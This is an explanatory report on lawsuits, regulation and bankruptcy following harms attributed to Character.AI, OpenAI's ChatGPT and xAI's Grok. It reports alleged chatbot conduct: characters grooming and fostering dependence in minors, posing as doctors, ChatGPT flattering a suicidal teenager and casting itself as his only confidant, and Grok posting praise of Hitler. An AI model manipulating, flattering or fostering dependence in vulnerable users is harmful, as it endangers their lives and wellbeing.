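# AI harms blamed on a single developer, and whether general rules followed: Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI's Grok

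## The incidents, and how a response to one firm differs from a rule for all

Since 2024, several harms linked to AI chatbots have each become associated with a single company. Two American teenagers died by suicide after months of conversation with chatbots, one on Character.AI and the other on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in public posts and some months later produced sexualised pictures of real people. Each time, families, journalists or officials blamed the product's developer. Whether anything changed for other companies that sell similar software is a separate question and harder to establish.

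Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, many from fiction. Sewell Setzer III, a user, died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a US Senate subcommittee that hers was the first such suit against an AI company in the country. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported the suit that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reconstructed the sequence of events around Grok's posts.

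| Date | Product and company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Character.AI (Character Technologies) | Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide after some ten months on the app, whose characters, his mother alleged, had groomed him sexually and made him dependent on them. |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide after months of confiding in ChatGPT, which, his parents allege, encouraged him. |
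| July 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X, days after xAI had changed its instructions. |
| Winter 2025–26 | Grok (xAI) | People used Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. |

Most of what the public knows about the two deaths comes from complaints, which set out the plaintiffs' accusations, and no jury has considered either one. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots. NPR also interviewed Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana died in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Juliana had begun talking to chatbots at 13 and, like Setzer, had used Character.AI.

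### Companion chatbots, and assistants that act as one

A companion chatbot is an AI system that holds continuing, human-like conversations meant to meet a user's social needs. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) distinguishes these systems from informational and customer-service bots because they often have a name and a personality, and the exchanges continue until they resemble a relationship. It cites a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. It also cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults using one credited it with temporarily stopping suicidal thoughts, so there are reported benefits as well as alleged harms.

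Character.AI is a clear case. ChatGPT is less clear because OpenAI offers it as a general assistant for writing, coding and homework. But both products run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce a plausible reply to whatever a person types, whether a confession or an algebra problem. Garcia told the senators that human-sounding mannerisms, constant validation, memory of earlier talks and availability at any hour hook children. A general assistant can have all of these features without being presented as a named character.

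Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, according to PPC Land's account of his parents' complaint. His parents allege that over the next months the chatbot came to present itself as "the only confidant who understood Adam", a phrase from their filing quoted in *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* (Duffy, 2025). If they are right, ChatGPT became a companion through the way Adam used it and the way it answered him, without OpenAI having to launch a companion product.

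The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, and covers software that gives adaptive, human-like replies and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts bots used only for customer service, office work and similar purposes, video-game bots that keep to the game, and voice-activated speakers that do not sustain a relationship. On a natural reading, the office-work exemption does not cover an assistant that people use for both work and company. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims takes a similar view, that outside the exemptions a chatbot's purpose does not decide whether the law applies. Future of Privacy Forum was less sure and expected continuing doubt about general-purpose products. NPR found that some of the state laws passed in 2026 exempt most of the most popular chatbots. A rule for "every companion chatbot"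 is not general in practice if it misses the products most people use.

### The legal terms

A wrongful-death suit is a civil claim, usually for money, in which a family alleges that someone's fault caused a death. Nobody goes to prison if it succeeds. Plaintiffs tend to plead more than one legal form of fault. Matthew and Maria Raine's complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), lists seven claims. Four of them cover bad design and missing warnings, with each of those two faults pleaded once as strict product liability and once as negligence.

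Product liability law makes a seller pay when a defective product, or the lack of a warning, causes harm. Under strict liability, the family must prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A negligence claim requires more, because the family must show that the company owed a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and failed to meet it.

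Courts developed strict liability for things like cars and water heaters, and AI companies argue that a chatbot is instead a service that delivers speech. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let Garcia treat the app as a product where her claims arose from its design, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within the app. The design did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report trouble, and gave characters human mannerisms. Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution. A later ruling that it is speech could defeat most such suits. The think tank AEI published an argument that the First Amendment does protect chatbot output, and that negligence claims would then mostly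 fail.

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, The Dispatch explains, a judge assumes all the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the plaintiff could then win. Conway's order therefore establishes nothing about what the app did to Sewell Setzer.

Section 230 is the US statute that protects online services from liability for content that others supply. If a user of X libels a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not X. The statute is a poor fit for text that a company's own model composes, such as Grok's posts. How poor a fit is open to argument, because a chatbot's reply depends partly on what the user typed, and Character.AI's users write many of the characters' descriptions themselves. Garcia alleged that even these custom characters draw mainly on the company's programming and training data.

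All of that applies existing law to a new product. When a legislature creates a new duty, it must also decide who can enforce it. A private right of action lets injured people sue under the statute themselves. California's SB 243 includes one, with damages of at least $1,000 for each violation. If a statute has none, enforcement commonly falls to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Attorneys general can also sue companies under ordinary consumer-protection law, for example for deceiving customers. They don't need a bereaved family as a client, and they can ask a court to order a company to change its behavior. However, a judgment in such a suit binds only the defendant, not its competitors.

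### What it means to blame one developer

A harm is attributed to a single developer when people blame one company for it because its product played some part in the events. That attribution combines three claims that need quite different proof: that the product was involved, that it caused the harm, and that the firm alone was at fault.

Involvement is the easiest to show. Grok's posts were public on X until xAI deleted them. Private conversations leave logs, although the company may control access to them. Garcia testified that Character Technologies had claimed some of her son's last messages were trade secrets and that she had not been able to read them.

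Causation is much harder to prove. AEI points out that many factors influence suicides, so courts have to take the question case by case. Garcia's own pleadings show the difficulty. As the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarizes them, a therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder and attributed his troubles to social media. His mother argued that the app had caused his decline. A defendant would look for other causes, and both sides would have called experts at trial, but the family settled in January 2026. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes OpenAI's statement that at moments its systems "did not behave as intended" in sensitive situations, which admits malfunctions but leaves open whether any of them led to a death.

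With Grok, the posts were themselves the harm, so the causal question is why the software wrote them. xAI had just changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any user's message, to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek records Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The two accounts could both be true, but Musk's shifts some of the responsibility from xAI's edit to users.

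When people blame one developer for a harm, the claim they are least likely to notice making is that no other firm was at fault. That claim can be wrong because another company contributed to the same event. Garcia also sued Google, alleging that the model behind Character.AI was first developed there and that Google supplied the computing power to run it. Google replied that it neither made nor distributed the app. Judge Conway found that the allegations, if true, were enough to make Google liable as the maker of a component and for knowingly assisting Character.AI. The claim can also be wrong because competitors built the same flaw into their products. In March 2026, NPR reports, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, 36, sued Google over his suicide, which followed a relationship with its Gemini chatbot. The allegation is broadly similar to those against Character.AI and OpenAI. Google responded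 that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline.

A court cannot award damages for a death without finding that the defendant's conduct helped cause it, but a legislature can act on a risk before anyone has proved that a chatbot killed a particular person. Doubt about what caused Sewell Setzer's death is therefore a serious problem for a lawsuit and a smaller one for a statute. A legislature also has no good reason to regulate only one company unless the fault was peculiar to that company, so evidence that rivals share the design is directly relevant to whether the statute should cover them.

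### Four questions for telling the two kinds of response apart

A firm-specific response is a consequence that binds or changes only the company blamed, such as an apology, a product change, a settlement or a bankruptcy. For example, on the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A general rule is a legal duty that binds every company offering a certain kind of product, including those with no incident. Many responses don't fit neatly into either category, and four questions help to classify them.

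1. *Whom does it bind?* A settlement binds the parties who sign it. A statute binds whoever fits its definition, which is why the definitions above matter so much.
2. *Does it bind a firm with no incident?* A measure can reach several companies and still reach only those already in trouble, as a settlement between one family and three defendants would.
3. *Does the duty outlive the firm blamed?* If the company closes or sells its product, either the obligation goes with the product or it lapses.
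4. *Who can enforce it?* The answer may be an injured person, a public official, the other party to a contract, or nobody.

The third question became a practical one in October 2026, when Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, the form of US bankruptcy in which a company keeps operating under a court's supervision, and began looking for a buyer (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale of the company, its product or its user data would have to deal with outstanding safety and privacy issues. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that this was a notice reserving the states' rights, not a formal objection. The states had reason to send it, because a company's promises do not automatically pass to whoever buys its assets. The duties in SB 243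 would apply to a buyer without such a notice. They fall on the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, so a buyer that kept the service running there would owe them from its first day.

### Three borderline cases

A court ruling against one company can work as a general rule. If a state's highest court rules for a family suing a chatbot company and holds that such companies must check their users' ages, the judgment binds only that company, but every lower court in the state must follow the reasoning. A rival with a clean record then has the same duty, and an injured person can invoke it. The duty remains even if the original defendant has gone out of business. However, the rule applies only in that state and operates mostly after someone has been harmed, through lawsuits that a family must have the will and the money to bring.

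But if the ruling comes from a trial court, other judges can choose whether to follow it, and it becomes a general rule only to the extent that they do. Judge Conway's order is a trial court ruling. In May 2026, a year after she issued it, Google asked a court in California to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide. It argued that chatbot outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Google had been a defendant in Conway's case, but her ruling did not stop it from contesting the point in another court.

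In September 2025 the FTC (2025), the US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It ordered them to explain, among other things, how they make money from users' attention, how they approve characters and how they test for harm to children. All seven offered chatbots to consumers, and the agency used a power meant for studies with no specific law-enforcement purpose, so the inquiry could include a company with no incident. The orders required the seven to answer questions but not to change their chatbots, and they placed no obligation on any other company. The duty ends once the answers are in, and only the government can enforce it. An inquiry of this kind can at most supply evidence for a rule that covers the whole industry.

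In a final hypothetical case, a company being sued by a family adds an alert to parents when a child's messages suggest danger, and within a year all its large rivals do the same. For users this might be the biggest change of the three, since it reaches most of them before any harm occurs. But no company is bound to offer the alert. A start-up can launch without it, any of the companies can drop it if it proves costly or unpopular, and no statute gives parents a right to a warning. By the four questions, the alerts are several firm-specific responses rather than a general rule.

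Even so, a voluntary safeguard can gain some legal force. If a company advertises the alert but fails to run it, a state attorney general has grounds to sue for deception. In negligence cases, American juries may consider what is customary in a trade when deciding what reasonable care required, so a company without the alert becomes easier to sue once nearly every chatbot has one.

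## Lawsuits, settlement and bankruptcy: Character.AI

Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful-death suit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024. A judge ruled that parts of her product-liability case could proceed, and the company barred children from its main feature. It settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October. Nearly all of these outcomes bound only Character Technologies, and at the end of 2026 it was unclear how many would bind whoever bought the app.

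### The complaint and its four defendants

Garcia sued in federal court in Florida and amended her complaint the following month. She argued that the app worked much as its makers intended and that this was dangerous for a child. She objected to the missing age checks, the human mannerisms and a memory that, she told the Senate, "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Her lawyers had good reason to attack the design, because a company can defend a chatbot's words as speech but would struggle to defend the lack of an age check that way.

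*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* lists the claims in Garcia's complaint. The core claims were wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Garcia also pleaded intentional infliction of emotional distress, which is harder to prove because it requires outrageous conduct that is deliberate or reckless. Under unjust enrichment, she sought to make the defendants give up what they had unfairly gained from Sewell, which did not require proof that the app caused his death. The last claim was under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection law that the state's attorney general can also enforce.

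The four defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had worked at Google before starting the company in 2021. In 2024 Google licensed their technology and rehired them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026). Press reports valued the deal at $2.7 billion. Garcia could name the two men because American law generally allows an injured person to sue the individuals responsible for a harmful decision as well as their employer.

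Google signed the licence about five months after Sewell died, so the licence cannot have contributed to his death, and Garcia had to rely on the help that Google had allegedly given earlier. But the deal suggests a practical reason to sue Google. Google had hired the founders and licensed the technology, while the app, its users and its legal risk stayed with a start-up that might not be able to pay a large judgment.

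### What the 2025 ruling decided

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, confirms that claims survived against all four defendants. The lawyers said the central issue was whether the large language model behind the chatbots was a defective product. Conway ruled more narrowly, treating the app as a product, and only for claims about its design. The distinction between app and model matters to other companies, many of which build their apps on another company's model.

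The defendants had asked Conway to dismiss the claims, arguing in part that the First Amendment barred them, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains. She left the speech question open because she thought they had not shown why words strung together by a language model are speech. A report from the Free Speech Center notes that she also let Character Technologies rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' "speech". These positions fit together awkwardly, because a right to receive speech helps the company only if the chatbots' output is speech, which Conway had not decided. The company could have raised the question again later in the case, with evidence about how its model composes a reply.

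*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the civil-liberties group FIRE, called the analysis in the judge's ruling cursory and said the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also concluded that she had got the speech question wrong. The history is a serious point in their favor, because American courts have mostly refused to hold musicians, film-makers and game publishers liable when a young person imitated their work or took their own life. But unlike a song, which is the same for every listener, a Character.AI character answered one child for months and adapted to what he typed. Garcia's objection to the missing age checks also did not depend on any particular message.

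Conway's distinction between design and expression is hardest to apply to the characters' human mannerisms, such as hesitations and endearments. Including them is a design decision, but they consist entirely of words. Banning them would restrict what the chatbot can say, but protecting them would let a company make its product as emotionally manipulative as it likes, as long as it does so through text. A trial and an appeal might have produced a workable test.

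When the parties settled, no appeals court had decided whether the app was a product or whether its output was speech. FIRE points out that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Character Technologies would have needed either permission to appeal or a final judgment. Judge Conway did not rule on a Section 230 defense because the company had not raised one in its motion to dismiss.

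### The changes to the app

Character.AI started changing its product well before any court could have ordered it to. Around the time Garcia sued, it announced a pop-up that directed users to a suicide-prevention line, a reminder that the characters were not real people, and a notice after an hour of continuous use. In December 2024 it introduced a separate, more restrictive model for users under 18. In March 2025 it added a weekly summary for parents, which showed how long a teenager had spent on the app and with which characters, but not the content of the conversations.

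There is some evidence that these measures fell short. In September 2025, some nine months after Character.AI launched its teenage model, Disney sent the company a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's copyrighted characters. Axios obtained the letter (*Scoop*, 2025), which cited a recent report by two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, that found the platform's chatbots engaged in "grooming and sexual exploitation". Disney had commercial reasons for quoting the report, and a test by campaigners can't establish how often safeguards fail for an ordinary user, but it can establish that they do fail.

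Character.AI went much further on October 29, 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18. It set daily time limits for a few weeks, then ended the chats by November 25. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters. The company also began to estimate users' ages instead of relying only on the birth date they entered. No government had ordered these changes, and the company could have reversed them.

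It is unclear how well the ban worked, because it relies on age estimates, and a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult keeps full access. A year later, more than 2.1 million US accounts still belonged to people registered as minors, according to the state attorneys general who intervened in the bankruptcy. The company had ended minors' conversations without deleting their accounts, so this figure doesn't measure how many children were still chatting. The ban also came too late for the families who had already sued, and it didn't address complaints that also concerned adults.

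### What the settlements ended

In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle cases from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, but did not disclose the terms. The Florida case was Garcia's. In one of the Colorado cases, Cynthia Montoya alleged that her daughter Juliana had told a character about suicidal thoughts and that the app had neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. The children in the Texas case had survived. One family in that case alleged that after a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents.

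These cases would have tested different parts of the law. The Texas case involved no death, so a jury would have had to decide what a company owes a child for psychological harm and for a damaged family. The Colorado case concerned a 13-year-old girl, an age at which the lack of an age check is particularly hard to defend. The claims against Google would have tested whether a company that supplies a model or computing power is liable for what another company builds with it, the question with the widest consequences for the industry. If juries and appeals courts had found such suppliers liable, every large developer that sells access to a model would have had a reason to check what its customers were doing with it.

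The settlements ended the cases before any jury heard evidence, and no court has found that a Character.AI chatbot caused a death. At trial, the families' lawyers could have questioned the engineers under oath about what the company knew of its youngest users, and much of the company's internal correspondence would have become public. Legislators, researchers and parents suing other companies could have used that material. Instead they have to work from the complaints, which were never tested at trial.

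Settling made sense for each family, even though it meant that no trial would answer the questions their cases raised for everyone else. A trial would have meant months of argument over whether a dead child's troubles had other causes, and the families might have lost. Later events also suggest they were wise to settle. Federal law automatically halts most private lawsuits against a company when it files for bankruptcy, so a family still waiting for its trial in October 2026 would have had to wait with the company's other creditors.

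### The suits by states

A private settlement doesn't bind a state. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in the same month as the settlements and, as BNN Bloomberg reports, alleged that its chatbots encouraged users to harm or kill themselves. Pennsylvania sued over chatbots that allegedly posed as doctors. Even a perfect ban on under-18s would not resolve the Pennsylvania case, because a character that claims a medical licence can also mislead adults. Other states and foreign regulators had opened investigations.

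Bankruptcy doesn't halt these suits as it does a family's, because the automatic halt has an exception for governments enforcing laws on health, safety or consumer protection. A state can therefore keep seeking an order against the company, but to collect a fine it must wait with the other creditors in the bankruptcy. If Character Technologies sells the app, an order to stop its chatbots from posing as doctors may also have little effect, because it would apply to a company that no longer has any chatbots, unless a court extended it to the buyer.

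### Why the company failed

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, listing assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million each. Three years earlier, it had raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in a round led by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The company emphasized different causes for its bankruptcy in public and in court. CBS News quoted its chief executive, Colin Adams, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", with the legal troubles first. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company put its high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", and wrote that AI entertainment was expensive to develop. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid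 From Disney* also summarized the company's explanation as high development costs.

The bankruptcy filings, as reported by Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, give the clearest evidence on the balance between the two. The company told the court that enormous legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was badly unsustainable even without them. It had spent heavily on running its models and earned little, and its attempts to make the product cheaper to run did not rescue it. This account deserves more weight than the press statement because a company that misleads a bankruptcy court risks penalties. It also runs against the company's interest in one respect, since a business seeking a buyer would rather blame old lawsuits, which a buyer can avoid, than running costs, which the buyer will inherit.

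The lawsuits may have made it harder for the company to cover its operating costs, because legal trouble can scare off investors and a company that loses money every month depends on them. Ending chat for teenagers presumably reduced revenue too. Nobody outside the company can quantify these effects while the settlement terms are secret. OpenAI and Google face comparable suits but have not gone bankrupt, and the obvious difference is that they can afford to defend themselves. On this evidence, the company would probably have failed anyway, but the litigation probably made it fail sooner.

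That makes the bankruptcy a weaker warning to other companies. If lawsuits over children's deaths had destroyed a profitable company, every competitor would have had a strong reason to redesign its chatbots. Competitors could reasonably conclude from Character Technologies' case instead that they need cheaper computing and more paying subscribers.

### Disney's licence

Disney was involved from the first day, offering $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the company's intellectual property. It acted as the stalking horse, a first bidder whose offer sets a minimum that others can beat. Disney also planned to hire most of the company's staff, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). Thirteen months earlier, Disney had accused Character.AI of exploiting Disney characters in a way that endangered children.

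Wired reported that Disney had asked Character.AI to go bankrupt. According to Park's (2026) summary of the report, *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, Disney wanted the start-up's trust-and-safety technology, which detects and blocks harmful conversations, and other intellectual property, but not its legal problems. A company that buys another outright normally takes on its debts and lawsuits. If it buys only selected assets through a bankruptcy court, those liabilities stay with the old company, whose creditors share the proceeds of the sale.

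Disney probably needed a bankruptcy because it wanted Character.AI's employees as well as a licence. A licence alone doesn't ordinarily make the licensee responsible for the licensor's past conduct. But if a large company takes a struggling start-up's technology and most of its workers, an injured family can argue that the two businesses have in substance merged and that the larger one should pay. Creditors can also challenge a private deal later on the ground that the price was too low. A court-approved sale gives the buyer considerable protection from both arguments. The deal's structure fits Wired's account, but it would also fit a simpler one in which Character.AI was running out of money and Disney was the best buyer available.

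Google's 2024 deal was structured similarly, with a non-exclusive licence and the transfer of key people. Google made its deal without a bankruptcy court and became a defendant, though mainly over what it had allegedly done before the deal. Disney has no comparable history with the app, and its strongest connection before October 2026 was a letter of complaint.

Few duties, if any, pass to Disney with the licence. Liability for past conversations stays with Character Technologies, and so does the ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, which was only a company policy. If Disney builds a chatbot with the technology, it will have the same duties as any other company that sells one, regardless of who wrote the code. A family could sue it over a defective design, and California's SB 243 would apply if the product met its definition of a companion chatbot.

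Character.AI's safeguards might spread to Disney. Character.AI developed at least some of its safety tools under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, and those tools were reportedly a main reason for Disney's purchase. If Disney uses them, children on its service will benefit from what Character.AI learned. But the duty to have safeguards does not carry over, so Disney would be free to switch them off.

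### The sale of the app and its conversations

The app needed a separate buyer, and Character.AI had said it would shut the service down if none appeared. On November 14 the company nominated Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had bid $10 million, as the opening bidder. The LLC had been formed in Delaware the day before. Character.AI tried to keep the people behind it secret, but Dupré reports that the judge would approve the nomination only if the company named them. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

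Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale because they said it would hand over the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) quotes their description of the data, which included sexually explicit conversations with children, confidences to characters posing as therapists, and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. In *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, a release from Oregon's justice department, Duncan (2026) objected that nothing required the buyer to protect the data.

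In November, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for the handling of user data, but the company's draft sale contract included none of them (Rijo 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The version signed on November 16 contained statements about users' consent, age checks and the company's dealings with attorneys general, but these were the seller's assurances to the buyer and expired when the sale closed (Rijo 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after the sale. The contract also required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without users' further consent and clearing the buyer of liability for "any user interactions" before the sale.

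That last term would matter to people who haven't yet sued. A teenager harmed by the app in 2025 might not make the connection until years later, and by then Character Technologies may have no money left. Courts do not always enforce such an order. After General Motors sold its business in bankruptcy in 2009, a federal appeals court let some car owners sue the new company because the old one had known about faulty ignition switches and had not given them proper notice before the sale. Former Character.AI users might make a similar argument, but that decision does not bind courts in Delaware, and they would have to litigate for years to find out whether the argument works.

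Competition raised the price considerably. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). With Disney's $20 million, the cash comes to $44.7 million, less than the lowest figure the company gave for its liabilities. Unless the company has substantial other assets or the buyer takes over some of the debts, its creditors, including anyone with an unpaid injury claim, will not be paid in full.

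The states appear to have won a concession on user data. Character.AI announced that it would not transfer under-18 accounts or their data to the buyer. It denied that it was selling user data to "a data buyer" and said adults' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their characters and chat histories. By the attorneys general's figures, about 19 million US accounts would still transfer. Some presumably belong to children who gave a false age, and others to adults who wrote their messages as children. The company did not say in its announcement whether it would delete the minors' data it kept.

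Character.AI also described Smirks and Pangs as committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards, but a statement in a press release is much weaker than a contract term. If the new owner reopened chat to 15-year-olds, it would break the previous owner's policy but not necessarily any agreement. Without an agreement forbidding the change, only a statute or a court order could stop it. California's SB 243 regulates how operators treat minors but does not require operators to exclude them.

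The bankruptcy judge can still change this. A hearing on both sales is due on December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company hopes to complete the sales by the end of the month. The states want the order approving the sale to include conditions. But under the November contract, the order could not impose obligations the buyer had not agreed to. If the winning bid keeps that term, strict privacy conditions might allow Smirks and Pangs to withdraw. Character.AI would then turn to its backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC.

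## Lawsuits and state enforcement against one firm: OpenAI

OpenAI can afford its lawsuits far better than Character Technologies could. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, it valued the company at more than $850 billion. Adam Raine's parents filed the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT in August 2025. Private plaintiffs have since filed dozens more suits, and nine states have their own cases. Meanwhile, OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT treats teenagers and people in distress, largely deciding for itself what to change.

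### The design choices the Raines blame

Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025), which the Raines' lawyers filed in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, argues that ChatGPT worked as OpenAI had designed it. The family sued three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and up to twenty employees and investors whose names it did not yet know. Most of the alleged defects concern GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

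One of them is memory, which let GPT-4o save details from a conversation and use them in later ones. OpenAI turned it on by default. The family alleges that ChatGPT built up a detailed picture of Adam's beliefs and troubles, and that this helped keep him talking. The stored details allegedly included his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". If so, OpenAI had the information it needed to recognize that a child was in danger.

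The complaint also blames sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was explaining why it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update released in late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died. The version he used may have had a milder form of the same fault.

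The allegation about long conversations has better support. In August 2025 OpenAI published GPT-4o's scores on two kinds of test that covered instructions for self-harm. The model scored 100% when testers sent a single harmful message and 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The tests may also have differed in difficulty, so length may not explain the whole drop. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. According to the complaint, Adam and ChatGPT were eventually exchanging more than 650 messages a day, so a test of single messages is weak evidence about his case.

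OpenAI also ran software that scored messages for signs of danger. It allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and the weekly number rose from two or three in December 2024 to over twenty by April, but nothing ended the conversations. The family points out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, and argues that OpenAI could have blocked talk of suicide in the same way. In one of the complaint's examples, ChatGPT declines a request and then offers to help with something else. That supports the claim that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse more firmly, but it does not show that the company already had a working way to end a conversation. The software also gave a risk score of 0% to an image Adam sent on the day he died. The family presents this as another failure, but it also suggests that OpenAI's systems detected less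 of what was happening than the rest of the complaint implies.

The last design allegation is that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, one day before Google presented a new version of its Gemini model, and that this cut months of planned safety tests to a week. The complaint quotes an OpenAI employee who said, "We basically failed at the process." The connection to Adam's death is weak. The team that described its testing as squeezed assesses catastrophic risks, and the family would have to show that with more time someone would have tested long conversations with a distressed teenager. By the family's own account, OpenAI tested the model almost entirely with single messages, so a longer schedule might only have added more single-message tests with perfect scores.

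In October 2025 the family made the more serious accusation that OpenAI had knowingly removed protections. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI originally programmed ChatGPT to refuse questions about self-harm. Five days before the launch of GPT-4o, it allegedly replaced this rule with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

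The sequence fits the family's theory but does not prove it, because a teenager whose condition was worsening might have written more under either rule. OpenAI may have had a defensible reason for the first change. A flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected, and crisis lines train their volunteers to keep people talking. But those volunteers can also send help, and ChatGPT had no comparable way to act on what Adam told it.

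### The claims, and what the family wants a court to order

Under California law, the Raines can prove that ChatGPT's design was defective by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. OpenAI would probably rather argue about risks and benefits, because it can point to the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without coming to harm.

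Besides the claims about design and warnings, the family pleaded wrongful death, a survival action and a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. A survival action covers claims the dead person could have brought if he had lived, including for his own suffering. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under it, the family argues, among other things, that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence.

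The family attached its demand for changes to ChatGPT to the unfair-competition claim. It wants an order that would require OpenAI to:

- verify users' ages, and obtain parents' consent for minors
- end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of suicide or self-harm
- tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts
- make refusals on these subjects impossible to get around
- warn users about psychological dependence
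- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

Most of these measures would fit in a statute. The complaint argues that they would protect all users, but they would protect only people who use ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on November 25, 2025. In the filing, quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called Adam's death a tragedy but "not caused by ChatGPT". It wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

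The family accepts that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned crisis resources, but calls these referrals perfunctory because the conversation then carried on. A jury would have to decide whether a hundred referrals are evidence that the safeguard worked or that it had plainly failed long before the last one.

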